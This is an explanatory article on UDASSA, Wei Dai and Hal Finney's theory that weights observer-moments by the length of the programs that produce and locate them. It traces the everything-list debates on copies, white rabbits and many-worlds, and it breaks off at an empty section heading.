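# UDASSA: Wei Dai and Hal Finney's measure over observer-moments

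## What problem did UDASSA set out to solve?

UDASSA is a theory of what a conscious being should expect to experience if every possible universe exists. It gives each moment of experience a weight that roughly halves with every extra bit in the shortest computer program that can produce that moment. Under the theory, a being should regard its present moment as randomly drawn according to these weights.

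UDASSA is named after its two parts, the universal distribution and the Absolute Self-Selection Assumption. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer, worked out the core idea in January 1999 on the everything-list, an email discussion list he had founded a year earlier. The programmer Hal Finney, another member, later developed the idea and named it. Finney wrote the post *UD + ASSA* (2005) in reply to a request that members summarise their favourite theory of how everything exists. His web page *Summary of UDASSA* repeats most of that post, adds definitions, and credits Dai, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. Dai turned against the theory in 2007.

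### The everything-list

The list grew out of a January 1998 conversation on an older forum, the Extropians mailing list. After another member pointed to a paper by Schmidhuber, Dai (1998) remarked in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God* that its ideas were close to Tegmark's, although neither author cited the other. Dai thought the idea that all possible universes exist was probably an old one. Marvin Minsky had mentioned it in *The Society of Mind* but, as Dai recalled, had not known what to make of it. The realisation that the idea has non-trivial consequences seemed new to Dai.

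A few hours later, Dai (1998) announced a new mailing list in *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list* and proposed five questions. What is the set of all possible universes? What is a reasonable probability distribution for the universe that I am in? Why do we believe that the past and the future are both non-random, but that the future is more random than the past? Before we have observed anything about a universe, should we expect it to hold many observers, perhaps infinitely many? How can we predict the future and "postdict" the past? As starting points, Dai listed Tegmark's paper, Schmidhuber's, and one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the Doomsday argument, an argument about humanity's future based on one's place in the order of births.

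Tegmark's ensemble contains every mathematical structure. His *Is "the theory of everything" merely the ultimate ensemble theory?* argues that a theory on which only some structures exist physically leaves unexplained why those exist and others don't. For example, it would have to explain why a world in which the proton weighs about 1,836 times as much as the electron exists, when a world with a ratio of 1,996 does not. Tegmark instead proposed that every structure free of contradiction exists physically, and that if a structure is complex enough to contain self-aware parts, those parts perceive a real world around them.

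Schmidhuber's ensemble contains every universe that a computer could simulate, each one evolving in discrete steps through states that a finite number of bits can describe. Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, showed how a single program could run them all. It gives every second step to the first program in an alphabetical list, every second one of the remaining steps to the second program, and so on down the list, so that it eventually reaches each time step of each universe. Computer scientists call this dovetailing. (List members often used "UD" for a Universal Dovetailer of this kind, and Finney had to warn readers in 2005 that the UD in UDASSA meant something else.)

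The dovetailing program is very short, whereas a program that computes only one particular universe, with all its accidental details, is usually very long. Tegmark made the same point with whole numbers, noting that a typical large number n takes about log₂ n bits to specify, but a trivial program lists every whole number. Judged by program length, an ensemble of all universes is a simpler hypothesis than a single universe, which is a good part of why people on the list took it seriously.

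### Why "everything exists" predicts nothing on its own

The assumption that every computable universe exists is simple, but it makes prediction difficult. Many of these universes would share our history exactly up to this moment and then diverge. If someone drops a slice of buttered bread now, it will hit the floor in some of them and the ceiling in others. Schmidhuber counted the possibilities: with an alphabet of three symbols, there are 3ⁿ possible continuations of length n, and most have nothing to do with what came before. The claim that all of them exist gives no reason to expect the bread to hit the floor. To form expectations, an observer needs a measure, which assigns each possibility a weight.

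*Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, a longer paper by Schmidhuber from 2000, shows how predictions depend on the prior. Let P(x) be the prior probability of universe x, and suppose you know only that your universe contains you. If x contains you, then by Bayes' rule the probability that you are in x is P(x) divided by the sum of P(z) over all universes z that contain you. Knowing that you exist rules out the universes without you but leaves the relative odds of the others as the prior set them. In Schmidhuber's terms, each choice of P is a separate "theory of everything", and you can't make predictions without choosing one.

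Giving every possibility the same weight is the obvious choice, but it works only if there are finitely many. Tegmark did this with a formula that sums over all mathematical structures consistent with one's observations, and he suggested that perhaps only finitely many perceptibly different structures contain observers. Probabilities have to add up to one, but equal weights on infinitely many structures add up to infinity if they are positive, however tiny, and to zero if they are zero. Schmidhuber had raised this against Tegmark in the 2000 paper, and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Re: measure problem*, put the passage to him again in a letter copied to the mailing list.

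Dai had used the same argument about observers. In an exchange with Bostrom, Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, granted that a universe may contain infinitely many observers, but held that in that case "I can't be equally likely to be any of them". Unequal weights can work, since 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on cover an infinite list and add up to one, but it is hard to say which observer should get the 1/2. Bostrom objected that any favoured starting point in an infinite universe looks as arbitrary as any other. Dai accepted some arbitrariness and compared the starting point to a physical constant, which a complete theory has to include even if nothing explains its value. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't explain where a non-arbitrary weighting might come from. Dai and Finney turned to the theory of computation to find one.

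### The universal distribution

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer, with unlimited memory, that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, much as there are many programming languages. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits, relative to one of these machines, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the machine output that string. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print a zero a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, since no program for it is much shorter than the record.

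Regular strings are rare because there are few short programs to produce them. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program that saves more than c bits. For a saving of more than 20 bits, that is fewer than one in a million.

Now feed the machine random bits, one coin toss at a time, in place of a program that somebody wrote. The universal distribution assigns to each string the probability that the machine outputs it. Any particular program of length L has a chance of 1/2ᴸ of coming up, so the measure of a string x is

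m(x) = the sum of 1/2ᴸ over all programs that output x, where L is the length of each program.

Short programs dominate this sum. By the coding theorem, which Schmidhuber cites, the total is within a constant factor of the shortest program's contribution. This is the basis for the rule of thumb in *Summary of UDASSA* that a string's measure is roughly 1/2 to the power of its Kolmogorov complexity. A string whose shortest program has 10 bits gets a measure of about 1/1,024, which is about 1,000 times the measure of a string whose shortest program has 20 bits (about 1/1,048,576). The ratio doubles with each further bit of difference.

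Finney chose this distribution over others because it is "dominant", meaning that, up to a constant factor, it gives every string at least as much weight as any other distribution in a very broad class. That class includes the universal distributions of other machines. If a 100-bit program lets machine B imitate machine A, then B's measure for any string is at least 1/2¹⁰⁰ of A's. The choice of machine does not matter in the sense that this bound is the same for all strings. But 2¹⁰⁰ is an enormous factor, so the choice can still matter a great deal when two strings differ in complexity by only a few dozen bits.

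Dai had a different kind of reason. *information content of measures* (Dai, 1999), written five days before the question that led to UDASSA, proposed a way to define how much information a whole probability distribution contains. Under that definition, only the universal distribution contains none. This property is attractive to someone who wants "everything exists" to remain a simple hypothesis after the weights are added.

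No algorithm can find the shortest program for every string, so nobody can compute the universal distribution exactly. But Finney thought approximations were good enough.

### From universes to moments of experience

Nobody can work out what to expect from a weighting over universes alone, because a universe may hold billions of people, each of whom lives through many moments. List members disagreed about what to assign the weights to. In *Global measure and "one structure, one vote"*, Jesse asked the others whether they meant to put their measure on all computations, all mathematical structures or all observer-moments.

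UDASSA assigns a measure to all information patterns and derives its predictions from the observer-moments among them. An observer-moment is a slice of one observer's conscious experience. Finney obtained these slices by dividing experience into units of time too short for any perceptible change.

The rule for reasoning about these slices extends Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption, under which you should think of yourself as a random selection from all observers, or from all those in some suitable "reference class". Bostrom later proposed a version for moments, the Strong Self-Sampling Assumption. His chapter *Observation Selection Theory* illustrates it with Mr. Amnesiac, the only observer who ever exists, who spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2 and cannot remember how long he has been anywhere. Because he already knows which observer he is, a rule about observers doesn't help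 him work out which room he is in. Under the rule about moments, he should be two-thirds confident at any time that he is in Room 1, because two-thirds of his moments are there.

Finney's Absolute Self-Selection Assumption (ASSA) likewise treats the present observer-moment as a random draw, but from all observer-moments, with probabilities set by the measure. In Bostrom's example, moments of equal length count equally, whereas under UDASSA one of Mr. Amnesiac's moments could count for more than another if a shorter program produces it. *UD + ASSA* states the principle as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object". Finney conceded that this seems to allow for your being a table or the number 3. He therefore proposed comparing only objects that resemble us in nature and complexity, but did not say how close the resemblance must be.

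Finney at first found the idea hard to accept. In *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, Finney (1999) complained on 27 January that if "me-now" is a random sample from all moments, consciousness seems to sit in Hal Finney for an instant, jump back to a slave in ancient Rome, and then visit an alien. He also asked what a person would notice if his measure rose for a moment, for example because a detailed X-ray of his brain had copied its state. Dai answered the next day that nothing jumps, because each moment of consciousness is simply where it is, and the feeling that it flows forward is an illusion. He added that nobody can directly experience their own measure. Dai had earlier compared measure to the odds in a card game, which no longer help you play once you have seen your hand but do help explain why you hold those cards. On this view measure is a tool for explanation,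 and Dai said outright that the premise of being a random selection could not yield new conclusions. Finney wanted more than explanation, and by 2005 he was claiming predictions as well.

### Does copying a mind add to its measure?

The discussion that produced UDASSA began with a question that Dai (1999) posed on 14 January in *consciousness based on information or computation?* Two computers that independently run the same conscious program on the same inputs should contribute twice as much to the measure of that consciousness as one computer would. Suppose instead that the second computer only copies the first one's state after every operation. If consciousness rests on computation, the copying adds nothing, because only one computation is taking place. If it rests on information, the measure doubles, because two copies of the program's state exist at any given time.

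One early response was that all that matters is whether a program runs at all, not how fast or how many times it runs. Dai pointed out that if everything exists, every conscious program runs somewhere, so every conscious experience would have the same measure. There could then be only finitely many possible experiences, because equal weights cannot be spread over an infinite set.

In his reply of 15 January, *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?* (1999), Finney denied that measure has to come from counting copies. He drew an analogy to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own branch. Critics sometimes object that any event with two outcomes should then have even odds, because the observer splits in two and each half sees one outcome. Finney answered that two branches can have inherently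 different measures without there being more copies of one than of the other. Quantum mechanics has a formula for those measures, but he wrote that it was "not so clear" whether anything similar could work for a theory on which everything exists.

The universal distribution fills that gap because it gives every pattern a weight without first counting copies. In 2005, however, Finney concluded that even exact copies add to the total measure. He reasoned from a picture of infinitely many universal machines running all possible programs, in which an object's measure is the fraction of machines that output it.

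Dai leaned towards information. *The implementation problem* (Mallah, 1999) quotes his reason, which was that nobody had a formal definition of what it means for a physical system to "instantiate" a computation. Mallah replied that nobody had defined when a system contains the right information either. In *Computability of consciousness* (1999), Finney described the difficulty as three claims that all seem true but cannot all be true. The claims are that which program a physical system is running is a matter of interpretation, that running the right program creates a mind, and that whether a given mind exists is an objective fact. If the first two are true, a sofa is thinking Einstein's thoughts under some contrived interpretation. Finney preferred to give up the first claim, arguing that the mapping from Einstein's brain to Einstein's mind is far simpler than any mapping from a sofa. He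 credited Dai with applying a similar idea to a multiverse.

Dai did so within days of asking the question. On the wiki page *UDASSA*, Issa Rice, who hosts an archive of the list, points to several of Dai's early posts and tentatively identifies one as the first description of the theory. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* tentatively dates the proposal to 21 January 1999. The account of this first version relies on Finney's restatement nine days later. Finney, who introduced it with "If I understand him", took Dai to be proposing that a program's contribution to a mind depends on the information needed both to create that mind and to locate it in the program's output.

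## How does UDASSA weigh an observer-moment?

Dai made a mind's measure depend on how much information it takes to locate that mind in a program's output, to answer a paradox about very short programs. A program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever is one of the shortest possible, so it gets a very large measure. Every pattern of information corresponds to some number, so the count eventually reaches a complete record of your mind at this moment. If each mind received the full measure of every program that outputs it, you should conclude that you are probably a number in a list. You could then predict nothing, because the same program outputs lawless experiences as readily as lawful ones.

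In Finney's account of Dai's answer, the mind is buried in an unimaginable amount of garbage. The address of a number in a list of all numbers is about as long as the number itself, so using the counting program doesn't shorten the description once the address is included. In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) described a similar case, a library of all possible books whose shelves branch letter by letter. To reach a book, a reader chooses its first letter, then its second, and so on, which takes as much effort as writing it.

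### The formula

Let n be the length in bits of a program that outputs a universe. Let m be the length of a locating program, which takes that universe as input and outputs one observer-moment. Together they contribute

1/2ⁿ × 1/2ᵐ = 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵐ

to the measure of the observer-moment. Its total measure is the sum of these contributions over all pairs of programs that output it.

The formula follows from the universal distribution. The two programs, run one after the other, form a single program of n + m bits that outputs the observer-moment, and random coin tosses produce that program with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵐ. The machine must be able to tell where the first program ends. Programs without this two-part structure, such as one that contains the observer-moment and prints it, also add to its measure. But Finney strongly suspected that two-part programs supply most of the measure of observers like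 us.

Finney illustrated the locating program's job with a man who is eating chocolate ice cream on his 30th birthday while listening to Beethoven's Fifth. A scan of his neural activity could be reduced to the essentials of the experience and written in a standard format. The locating program has to produce that record from the raw output of the universe program, which might be at the Planck scale, where a neuron is as vast as a galaxy is to us. The locating program therefore needs the brain's position in space and time, and a way to recognise which faint changes in that output amount to a neuron firing.

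Many universes contain the same observer-moment. Some differ from ours only in a distant galaxy, or in the result of a coin toss you haven't looked at yet. In others you are a simulation, or a brain with nothing around it. All of them add to the observer-moment's total measure, and Finney thought you live in all of them.

Giving less weight to observer-moments with longer addresses also produces the unequal weights Dai had wanted in his exchange with Bostrom about infinitely many observers. Addresses in an infinite universe get longer without limit, so the weights can shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. Paul Christiano (2011) counted this among the theory's attractions in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*. Finney was less comfortable with the unequal weights because they seem to imply that some point in space has more measure than any other, which did not strike him as very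 physical.

### Minds in crystals and vats of water

Moravec argued that with a large enough lookup table, an observer could interpret anything as a simulation of anything else. The jostling of atoms in a rock would then be the workings of a self-aware mind, under the right interpretation. Finney considered a vat of water the size of a brain. Each neuron-sized region holds billions of molecules, with billions of collisions in the time a neuron takes to fire. If you look only at the right few collisions, they match the firing of your neurons exactly.

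Under Dai's formula, a program that locates your mind in a vat of water has to specify which collisions to pick. Nothing in the water makes that specification shorter, so the program must in effect contain a full neural simulation. The same is true for the vibrations of atoms in a crystal. Both systems therefore contribute almost nothing to your measure, whereas your brain contributes a lot because a much shorter program can extract your mind from it. UDASSA thus replaces the yes-or-no question of whether the vat is conscious with the question of how much it contributes to a given mind's measure.

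Moravec would not have accepted this weighting. He agreed that we may never find the minds in rocks among the chaotic interpretations, but held that they make complete sense to themselves. Finney also found this view somewhat persuasive, since a pattern seems equally conscious whether or not noise surrounds it. James Higgo, another list member, objected on 1 February 1999 that Schmidhuber's one simple program generates all universes, so the noise does not matter. But locating one universe in that program's output takes about as many bits as the universe's own program, so the address adds back the bits that the simple program saves.

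Finney answered his own doubt by arguing that anyone who already favours short programs has no good reason to object to favouring short outputs. He admitted that one could also penalise programs for running a long time, and that no single system of penalties was clearly correct. By 2005 he had settled on the universal distribution, which weighs programs only by their length. This choice makes the rule definite but does not address the intuition that noise is irrelevant to a mind.

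### How many bits does a mind cost?

Finney (1999), in *Information content of the brain*, tried to quantify the argument. He used Ralph Merkle's estimates that a record of every molecule in a brain would take 2 × 10²⁷ bits, and a record of the synapses in the cerebral cortex only 10¹³. Finney called this gap embarrassingly large but continued anyway.

He estimated sensory input by taking vision as 10⁸ bits per second, ten times the data rate of television, and multiplying by five to cover the other senses. Over 70 years this comes to about 10¹⁸ bits. The table gives his estimates for a whole human life.

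| Method | Bits to produce the mind | Bits to locate it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting program | about 10² | about 10³⁹ |
| Brain simulated alone, with its sensory input hard-wired | 10¹⁸ for the input, plus 10¹³ to 2 × 10²⁷ for the brain state | none |
| Lawful many-worlds universe, searched with a template of a brain | about 10⁷ | 10¹³ to 2 × 10²⁷ |

The 10³⁹ in the first row is the length of a complete recording of the brain, at 2 × 10²⁷ bits per state and 100 states per second for 70 years. The 10⁷ in the last row covers the laws of physics and the initial conditions, which Finney expected to fit into a few megabytes at most.

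With the low estimate of brain state, the lawful universe needs 10¹³ bits, against 10¹⁸ for the isolated brain. The universe needs no separate bits for sensory input, because its laws compress everything that the brain will ever see. With the high estimate, Finney thought the two methods needed about the same number of bits, since the brain state dominates both. But measure depends on the difference in bits, not on the ratio. If the brain state takes the same number of bits either way, the isolated brain still needs about 10¹⁸ more for its input, which cuts its measure by a factor of 2 to the power of 10¹⁸. Finney's estimates therefore favour a real universe more strongly than he realised, provided that the template is no larger than the brain state it replaces.

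Finney's later figures were much lower because he replaced the template with an address. The universe program already produces every detail of the brain, so the locating program needs only a position and a rule for reading what is there. He estimated that about 300 bits would locate a brain-sized piece of space, and that the whole locating program could be under 1,000 bits. An observer-moment itself would surely take at least gigabytes to describe. He gave these figures in late spring 2005, in a post where he returned to Lee Corbin's question about whether observer-moments or universes are more fundamental. Finney was discussing that question with Corbin on 10 May, and Bruno Marchal was replying in the post's thread on 7 June.

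Finney did not show his working for the 300 bits, but a rough independent calculation supports it. The visible universe has a volume of about 4 × 10⁸⁰ cubic metres, and a brain about 1.3 × 10⁻³. The universe is therefore about 3 × 10⁸³ times larger, and it takes about 277 halvings, or 277 bits, to narrow it down to a brain-sized region. Picking out a tenth of a second from 13.8 billion years takes another 62 bits or so.

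The 1,000-bit figure is harder to believe. It leaves under 100 bytes for a program that recognises neurons in raw physics and translates their activity into a standard format. A list of the positions of tens of billions of neurons would not fit, so a short rule would have to find them. But even if Finney's figure was too low by a factor of a million, the locating program would take about 10⁹ bits, which is less than the gigabytes he assumed for the observer-moment.

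Another worry is that he compared only a few kinds of program. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested that the best compression of a mental state might look like a small universe very unlike the real one, and asked whether all of general relativity and quantum mechanics is really implicit in the mind of Socrates. Nobody can settle this by calculation, since no algorithm finds shortest programs in general.

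### What exists, and what you should expect to be

Finney's post *UD + ASSA* (10 July 2005) divides the theory into an ontology (what exists) and an epistemology (how we relate to it). In the ontology, only information objects exist, each with its own measure. These objects include integers, universes, programs, records of programs running, observers and observer-moments. Time has no special role, since it is one kind of relation among the parts of an object, and some universes may have no time dimension or several.

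UDASSA's epistemology is roughly the Absolute Self-Selection Assumption. Finney admitted that it was weaker than his ontology. The problem is that a literal random draw from all information objects would almost never pick an observer-moment. A very short program can output the number 3, for example, while an observer-moment takes at least hundreds of bits.

Finney avoided this result by restricting the comparison to objects like ourselves. He added that being an unconscious object need not be contradictory, because we all know from sleep what it is like to be unconscious. That comparison is weak, since sleepers wake up, unlike numbers. His answer therefore depends entirely on the restriction to similar objects, which does not come from the universal distribution. Rice's wiki page suggests leaving the restriction to a person's values instead. The number 3 keeps its enormous measure, but someone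 who uses UDASSA to make decisions need not care about it.

### Copies, size and speed

Finney's conclusion that exact copies count follows from the formula. If a universe contains two copies of an observer-moment, each with a locating program of m bits, the sum has two terms of 1/2ⁿ⁺ᵐ and the measure doubles. Having two copies therefore raises the measure as much as shortening a single copy's locating program by one bit, and having a thousand copies raises it about as much as shortening that program by ten bits.

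Size and duration also affect measure, because larger and longer-lasting things take fewer bits to locate. A brain with eight times the volume takes three fewer bits, so it has eight times the measure. An experience that lasts twice as long takes one fewer bit, which doubles its measure.

The idea that size counts came from Dai's reply to one of Finney's thought experiments. Suppose two computers running the same conscious program are gradually joined into one machine. There is no clear point at which two runs become one, so Finney concluded that the number of runs is not well defined. As Finney recalled in June 2002, Dai suggested that running on a computer twice as big might count as much as running twice. The total would then stay the same as the machines merge.

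The next day Finney extended the argument to speed. Suppose a life consists of the states ABCDE. Three simultaneous runs, slightly staggered, give the sequence AAABBBCCCDDDEEE, and so does one run at a third of the speed. In both cases each state takes up three times as much of spacetime. Finney granted that the argument was not airtight, but he had a very strong intuition that the cases are equivalent.

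He concluded that uploading, or transferring a mind to a computer, would be like "killing yourself to a 99.9% degree" if the computer ran the mind 1,000 times faster. It would be like having 1,000 copies of yourself and losing all but one. The loss would be greater on a smaller computer. In 2005 Finney tentatively accepted the result and compared such an upload to taking a large chance of dying. The comparison works for each moment taken separately, but a mind that runs 1,000 times faster for the same number of years has 1,000 times as many moments, so the total measure of its life need not fall.

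Nobody could notice any of this from the inside. Finney asked in 1999 whether someone who alternated between a big brain and a small one should be puzzled on the small-brain days. Dai answered "Perhaps", but thought that such a person should also take comfort in not having the experiences of someone formed out of bouncing air molecules.

These results conflict with a standard premise of computational theories of mind, that it makes no difference what a computer is made of or how it works. Finney warned in June 1999 that this might put the idea too far outside the philosophical mainstream for most people. Christiano came to see dropping the premise as a good thing, because his earlier way of counting simulations had turned out to be wildly inconsistent. He gave the example of splitting a computer two atoms thick into two layers. The split doubles the number of copies but makes each harder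 to specify, and at least in some circumstances the two effects cancel.

The size and speed effects depend on the shortest locating program using coordinates. If it can use landmarks instead, someone near a conspicuous object, such as a supermassive black hole, is easier to find than an identical person elsewhere. Rice found this stranger than the effect of size, because your measure would change as you walked around a park without your feeling any more or less real.

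### The many-worlds problem

Finney's figure of 300 bits assumes a universe with a single history. In 2005 he wrote that the approach had "one big problem" because the many-worlds interpretation makes the universe vastly larger. If the universe splits at every quantum event, the number of branches grows exponentially, and the locating program must find the observer among all of them. Finney credited the objection to Dai in *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (2005).

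Finney guessed that one observer-moment occupies about 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of a universe with a single history. For a many-worlds universe, he replaced the exponent of 1,000 with 2¹⁰⁰, so the program that locates the observer-moment would need about 10³⁰ bits. A program that printed the observer-moment directly would be far shorter, and the many-worlds universe would contribute essentially nothing to the observer-moment's measure.

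The search template from 1999 does not solve this. A template precise enough to single out one observer-moment already describes it, so a program that searches with the template is about as long as one that prints the observer-moment directly. It helps that the program need not find one exact branch, because every branch that contains the same observer-moment adds to its measure. The measure depends on the fraction of branches that contain it, which Finney could only guess.

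He considered whether this fraction might be large. Our existence might be much more inevitable than it seems, so that most branches produce the same people, including the members of the mailing list. He called this bizarre but not impossible.

He found it more attractive to suppose that most of our measure comes from universes in which quantum events have only one outcome, which physicists call collapse. But if the outcomes are truly random, the program for such a universe must contain one random bit for every two-way event, as many as it takes to pick one branch after the same number of splits. The program stays short only if the outcomes come from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic procedure that turns a short starting number, called a seed, into a long sequence that looks random.

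The universe would then be as predetermined as it is in Newtonian physics, and the seed would have fixed every apparent accident of our births before the Big Bang. Finney had earlier called this an ugly kludge. He also knew of no collapse interpretation that he considered coherent, and he noted the irony that a theory of the multiverse might count against many-worlds.

He had also hoped that some hidden structure among the branches would make observers much easier to locate, though he had only "the barest speculations" about how this might work. Christiano made a more specific proposal in 2011. Quantum mechanics assigns each outcome an amplitude, and under the Born rule, an outcome's probability is the square of its amplitude's size. For example, two outcomes with amplitudes of 0.6 and 0.8 have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.64. UDASSA would reproduce these probabilities if locating an observer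 effectively required about 1.47 extra bits in the first branch and about 0.64 in the second.

Christiano hoped that the number of ways to specify an observer-moment would depend on the squared size of the corresponding part of the universal wavefunction, the quantum state of everything. The Born rule would then be a consequence of UDASSA and not a separate law. He said he would tentatively reject this version of the multiverse if that dependence did not hold. He also acknowledged that someone would have to rule out other efficient ways of specifying observer-moments.

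Success would give the right relative odds for different branches, but it would not by itself remove Finney's difficulty, because the program that finds an observer-moment among all the branches would still have to be shorter than the one that prints it directly.

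## Does UDASSA explain why the world is orderly?

A measure over all universes is useful only if it makes an orderly world likely. Nick Bostrom raised this problem in January 1998, in the same Extropians thread that led Dai to found the everything-list. In the passage Finney quoted, Bostrom argued that for every possible world like ours there are countless others in which pink elephants sometimes appear out of nowhere, or blue blobs form over houses whose street numbers are prime. If all these worlds exist, why don't we live in one of them? Finney replied that he had only meant universes with different physical constants, but conceded that this set might be just as limited as the single universe he had wanted to avoid.

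Alastair Malcolm (2000) told the list in *WR/Induction failure problem* that the philosopher John Leslie had a similar reason for dismissing the idea that all possible universes exist. Leslie objected that induction, expecting past regularities to continue, would fail, as it does for the falling slice of buttered bread if every continuation counts equally. List members called this the white rabbit problem, where a white rabbit is any event that breaks the apparent laws of nature.

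In a July 1999 exchange with Mallah, Malcolm imagined a "contrived" universe that came into existence in 1850. Its description is just a list of every particle's position and momentum, chosen so that the inhabitants believe in simple laws. Such a list could also include a white rabbit scuttling across a ceiling, or anything else, so flawed lists seem to far outnumber lawful descriptions. Mallah answered that minds require computation, and that a list computes nothing because its earlier entries do not cause the later ones. UDASSA cannot use this reply because it gives measure to every information pattern, whatever produced it, so it has to show that lawless experiences have little measure.

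### Standish's "don't care" bits

Russell Standish, who directed a computing unit at the University of New South Wales, offered a solution on 14 July 1999 in *White Rabbits, Measure and Max*. He proposed treating every description of a universe as an infinite string of bits. The first n bits determine the universe, and the rest, called "don't care" bits, make no difference to it. If all infinite strings are equally likely, those that begin with a given n bits make up 1/2ⁿ of the total.

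Malcolm replied the same day that simple universes have more total measure than complex ones only if there are not too many complex ones. If our universe takes n bits to specify and a typical contrived universe takes m, the contrived universes have less measure in total only if there are fewer than 2ᵐ⁻ⁿ of them. A person could notice only a limited number of deviations in a lifetime, but Malcolm also counted unseen ones, such as rabbits under the floorboards or in the Andromeda galaxy. He worried that there might be enough of these for the contrived universes to outweigh ours.

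Standish answered by imagining a universe program with a bug that makes it read on into the "don't care" bits. Those bits are random, so the result is nearly always noise, which the inhabitants would not recognise as a fault. A recognisable flying rabbit would need about 10²³ particular bits, because no physical process produced it that could shorten its description. Its chance of appearing is therefore about 1 in 2 to the power of 10²³. Two days later Malcolm wrote that Standish "may just have come up with the solution". In 2000 he recast the argument in terms of axioms, arguing that a world whose laws change at some future moment needs extra axioms, which leaves fewer free to vary, so there are fewer versions of it.

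UDASSA also has its own answer to the problem of invisible rabbits. Universes that differ only in ways you cannot perceive contain the same observer-moment, so those with invisible rabbits add to the measure of your orderly experience, and only those with visible rabbits add to the measure of disorderly ones.

Standish, in *Why Occam's Razor*, later replaced Schmidhuber's universal machine with observers who read a string bit by bit and attach meanings to it. Evolution has made these observers good at ignoring noise, because an animal must quickly tell a lion from a lion-shaped rock. Finney (2005), in *Questions on Russell's "Why Occam" paper*, could not tell whether observers look at the strings or live in them. UDASSA avoids this confusion by keeping the universal machine, but somebody then has to choose which machine to use.

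### Why random programs favour simple worlds

Favouring short programs can look like an assumption chosen to get the right answer. In January 2004 Jesse Mazer objected that if all programs count equally, the laws of nature should be more complex than any rule we can think of. Only finitely many programs are shorter than a given length, and infinitely many are longer. Wolfram Science similarly argues that the overwhelming majority of possible rules are not simple, so the existence of all of them gives no reason to expect simple laws.

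Finney argued that equal treatment favours short programs. If a universal machine reads an endless tape of random bits but executes only the first L, every tape that starts with those L bits represents the same program. A random tape starts with them with probability 1/2ᴸ, which is the weight that the universal distribution gives the program. For example, of all the ways to fill the first 100 places on the tape, 2⁹⁰ start with a given 10-bit program and only 2⁸⁰ with a given 20-bit program. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) likewise uses uniform sampling to derive Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the observations.

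Mazer asked why the machine would execute only finitely many bits, since a program that never halts could eventually read the whole tape. An observer-moment is a finite string, so a machine that writes one and then halts has taken finitely many steps and can have read only finitely many bits. Even if the universe goes on forever, the machine has to run it only as far as the moment that the locating program picks out. A tape that keeps the machine reading forever without finishing an observer-moment doesn't add to any observer-moment's measure.

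### How many exceptions are there?

Suppose a program produces a lawful world, and adding one exception to the laws takes 100 more bits. The world with the exception then has 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the lawful world's measure, which is less than one part in 10³⁰.

A real white rabbit would require a much longer program. Finney pointed out in June 2002 that a law that lets rabbits fly, but not other heavy wingless animals, has to define a rabbit in terms of subatomic particles. Stephen Wolfram had guessed that about five lines of Mathematica, his programming language, could express all the laws of our universe. Finney expected the rabbit exception to lengthen that program to billions of lines.

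But Finney had realised in December 2001 that there are also many possible exceptions. An exception that takes R bits to define cuts a world's measure by a factor of 2ᴿ, but R bits can define 2ᴿ different exceptions, so together the worlds with exceptions seem to have about as much measure as the lawful world. Dai replied that most exceptions look like random fluctuations. A program that produces exceptions meaningful to the inhabitants has to contain information about what they would find meaningful, which makes it much longer.

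Finney accepted that this rules out flying rabbits and dragons, but thought that an exception with a short description could still have large effects. In a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule, a single cell stuck at 1 might seem to radiate energy forever. By 2002 he estimated that worlds with rare exceptions might together be 1/10 to 1/2 as probable as the world with none. Physicists who create conditions that never occur naturally would then have a reasonable chance of discovering a "miracle", perhaps a reversed sign in the laws of physics. His estimate implies a 9% to 33% chance that our world has such an exception, so the failure to find one is only slight evidence against the estimate.

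The total has a firmer limit if programs are self-delimiting, so that each marks its own end and none is the beginning of another. This argument is a reconstruction based on the Kraft inequality, a standard result that Müller also uses in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. By this inequality, the weights 1/2ᴸ of all self-delimiting programs add up to at most one. Let the program for an exceptional world start with c bits that mean "apply an exception to these laws", followed by the n bits of the laws and a self-delimiting description of the exception. However many descriptions there are, their weights add up to at most one, so all the exceptional worlds of this form together have at most 1/2ᶜ of the lawful world's measure. If c is 10, that is less than a thousandth. Finney's 2ᴿ exceptions seem to lose no measure collectively only because his count leaves out the bits that mark where the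 description ends.

Induction requires even less, because the laws only have to hold now. Specifying one particular second since the Big Bang takes about 59 bits. Even if exceptional worlds had half the lawful world's measure, the chance of a failure in the next second would be about 1 in 10¹⁸, unless something made that second unusually easy to describe.

Under UDASSA, the locating program can also contain the exception. It could read your brain from a lawful universe and add a flying rabbit to the record before printing it. If the addition takes 100 bits, it cuts that program's contribution by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, just as a longer universe program would. The addition could be much shorter than Standish's 10²³ bits, because it only has to describe the experience of a rabbit, not its molecules. But lawful universes produce hallucinations and conjuring tricks without any such addition, so someone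 who sees a rabbit fly should suspect those first.

These comparisons consider observer-moments one at a time, whereas induction is about what comes next. A contributor to the thread *AUH/MWI/UDA* therefore distinguished two white rabbit problems. The contributor thought the universal distribution and the ASSA might explain why there are no white rabbits in an observer's past. Explaining their absence from the observer's future would require the Relative Self-Selection Assumption, which draws the next moment only from those that continue the present one. Finney held that anyone who faces a low-measure future and a high-measure one should expect the high-measure one.

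*Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (2017) proves a related result for a theory in which algorithmic probability, a close relative of the universal distribution, determines an observer's experiences. In this theory, a computable regularity that has held for long enough, even by chance, will tend to persist. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) turns this into a family of theories, one for each combination of induction method and set of possible states. The theorem derives stable laws from the theory's assumption that induction governs experience.

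### Can you get any answer by picking the measure?

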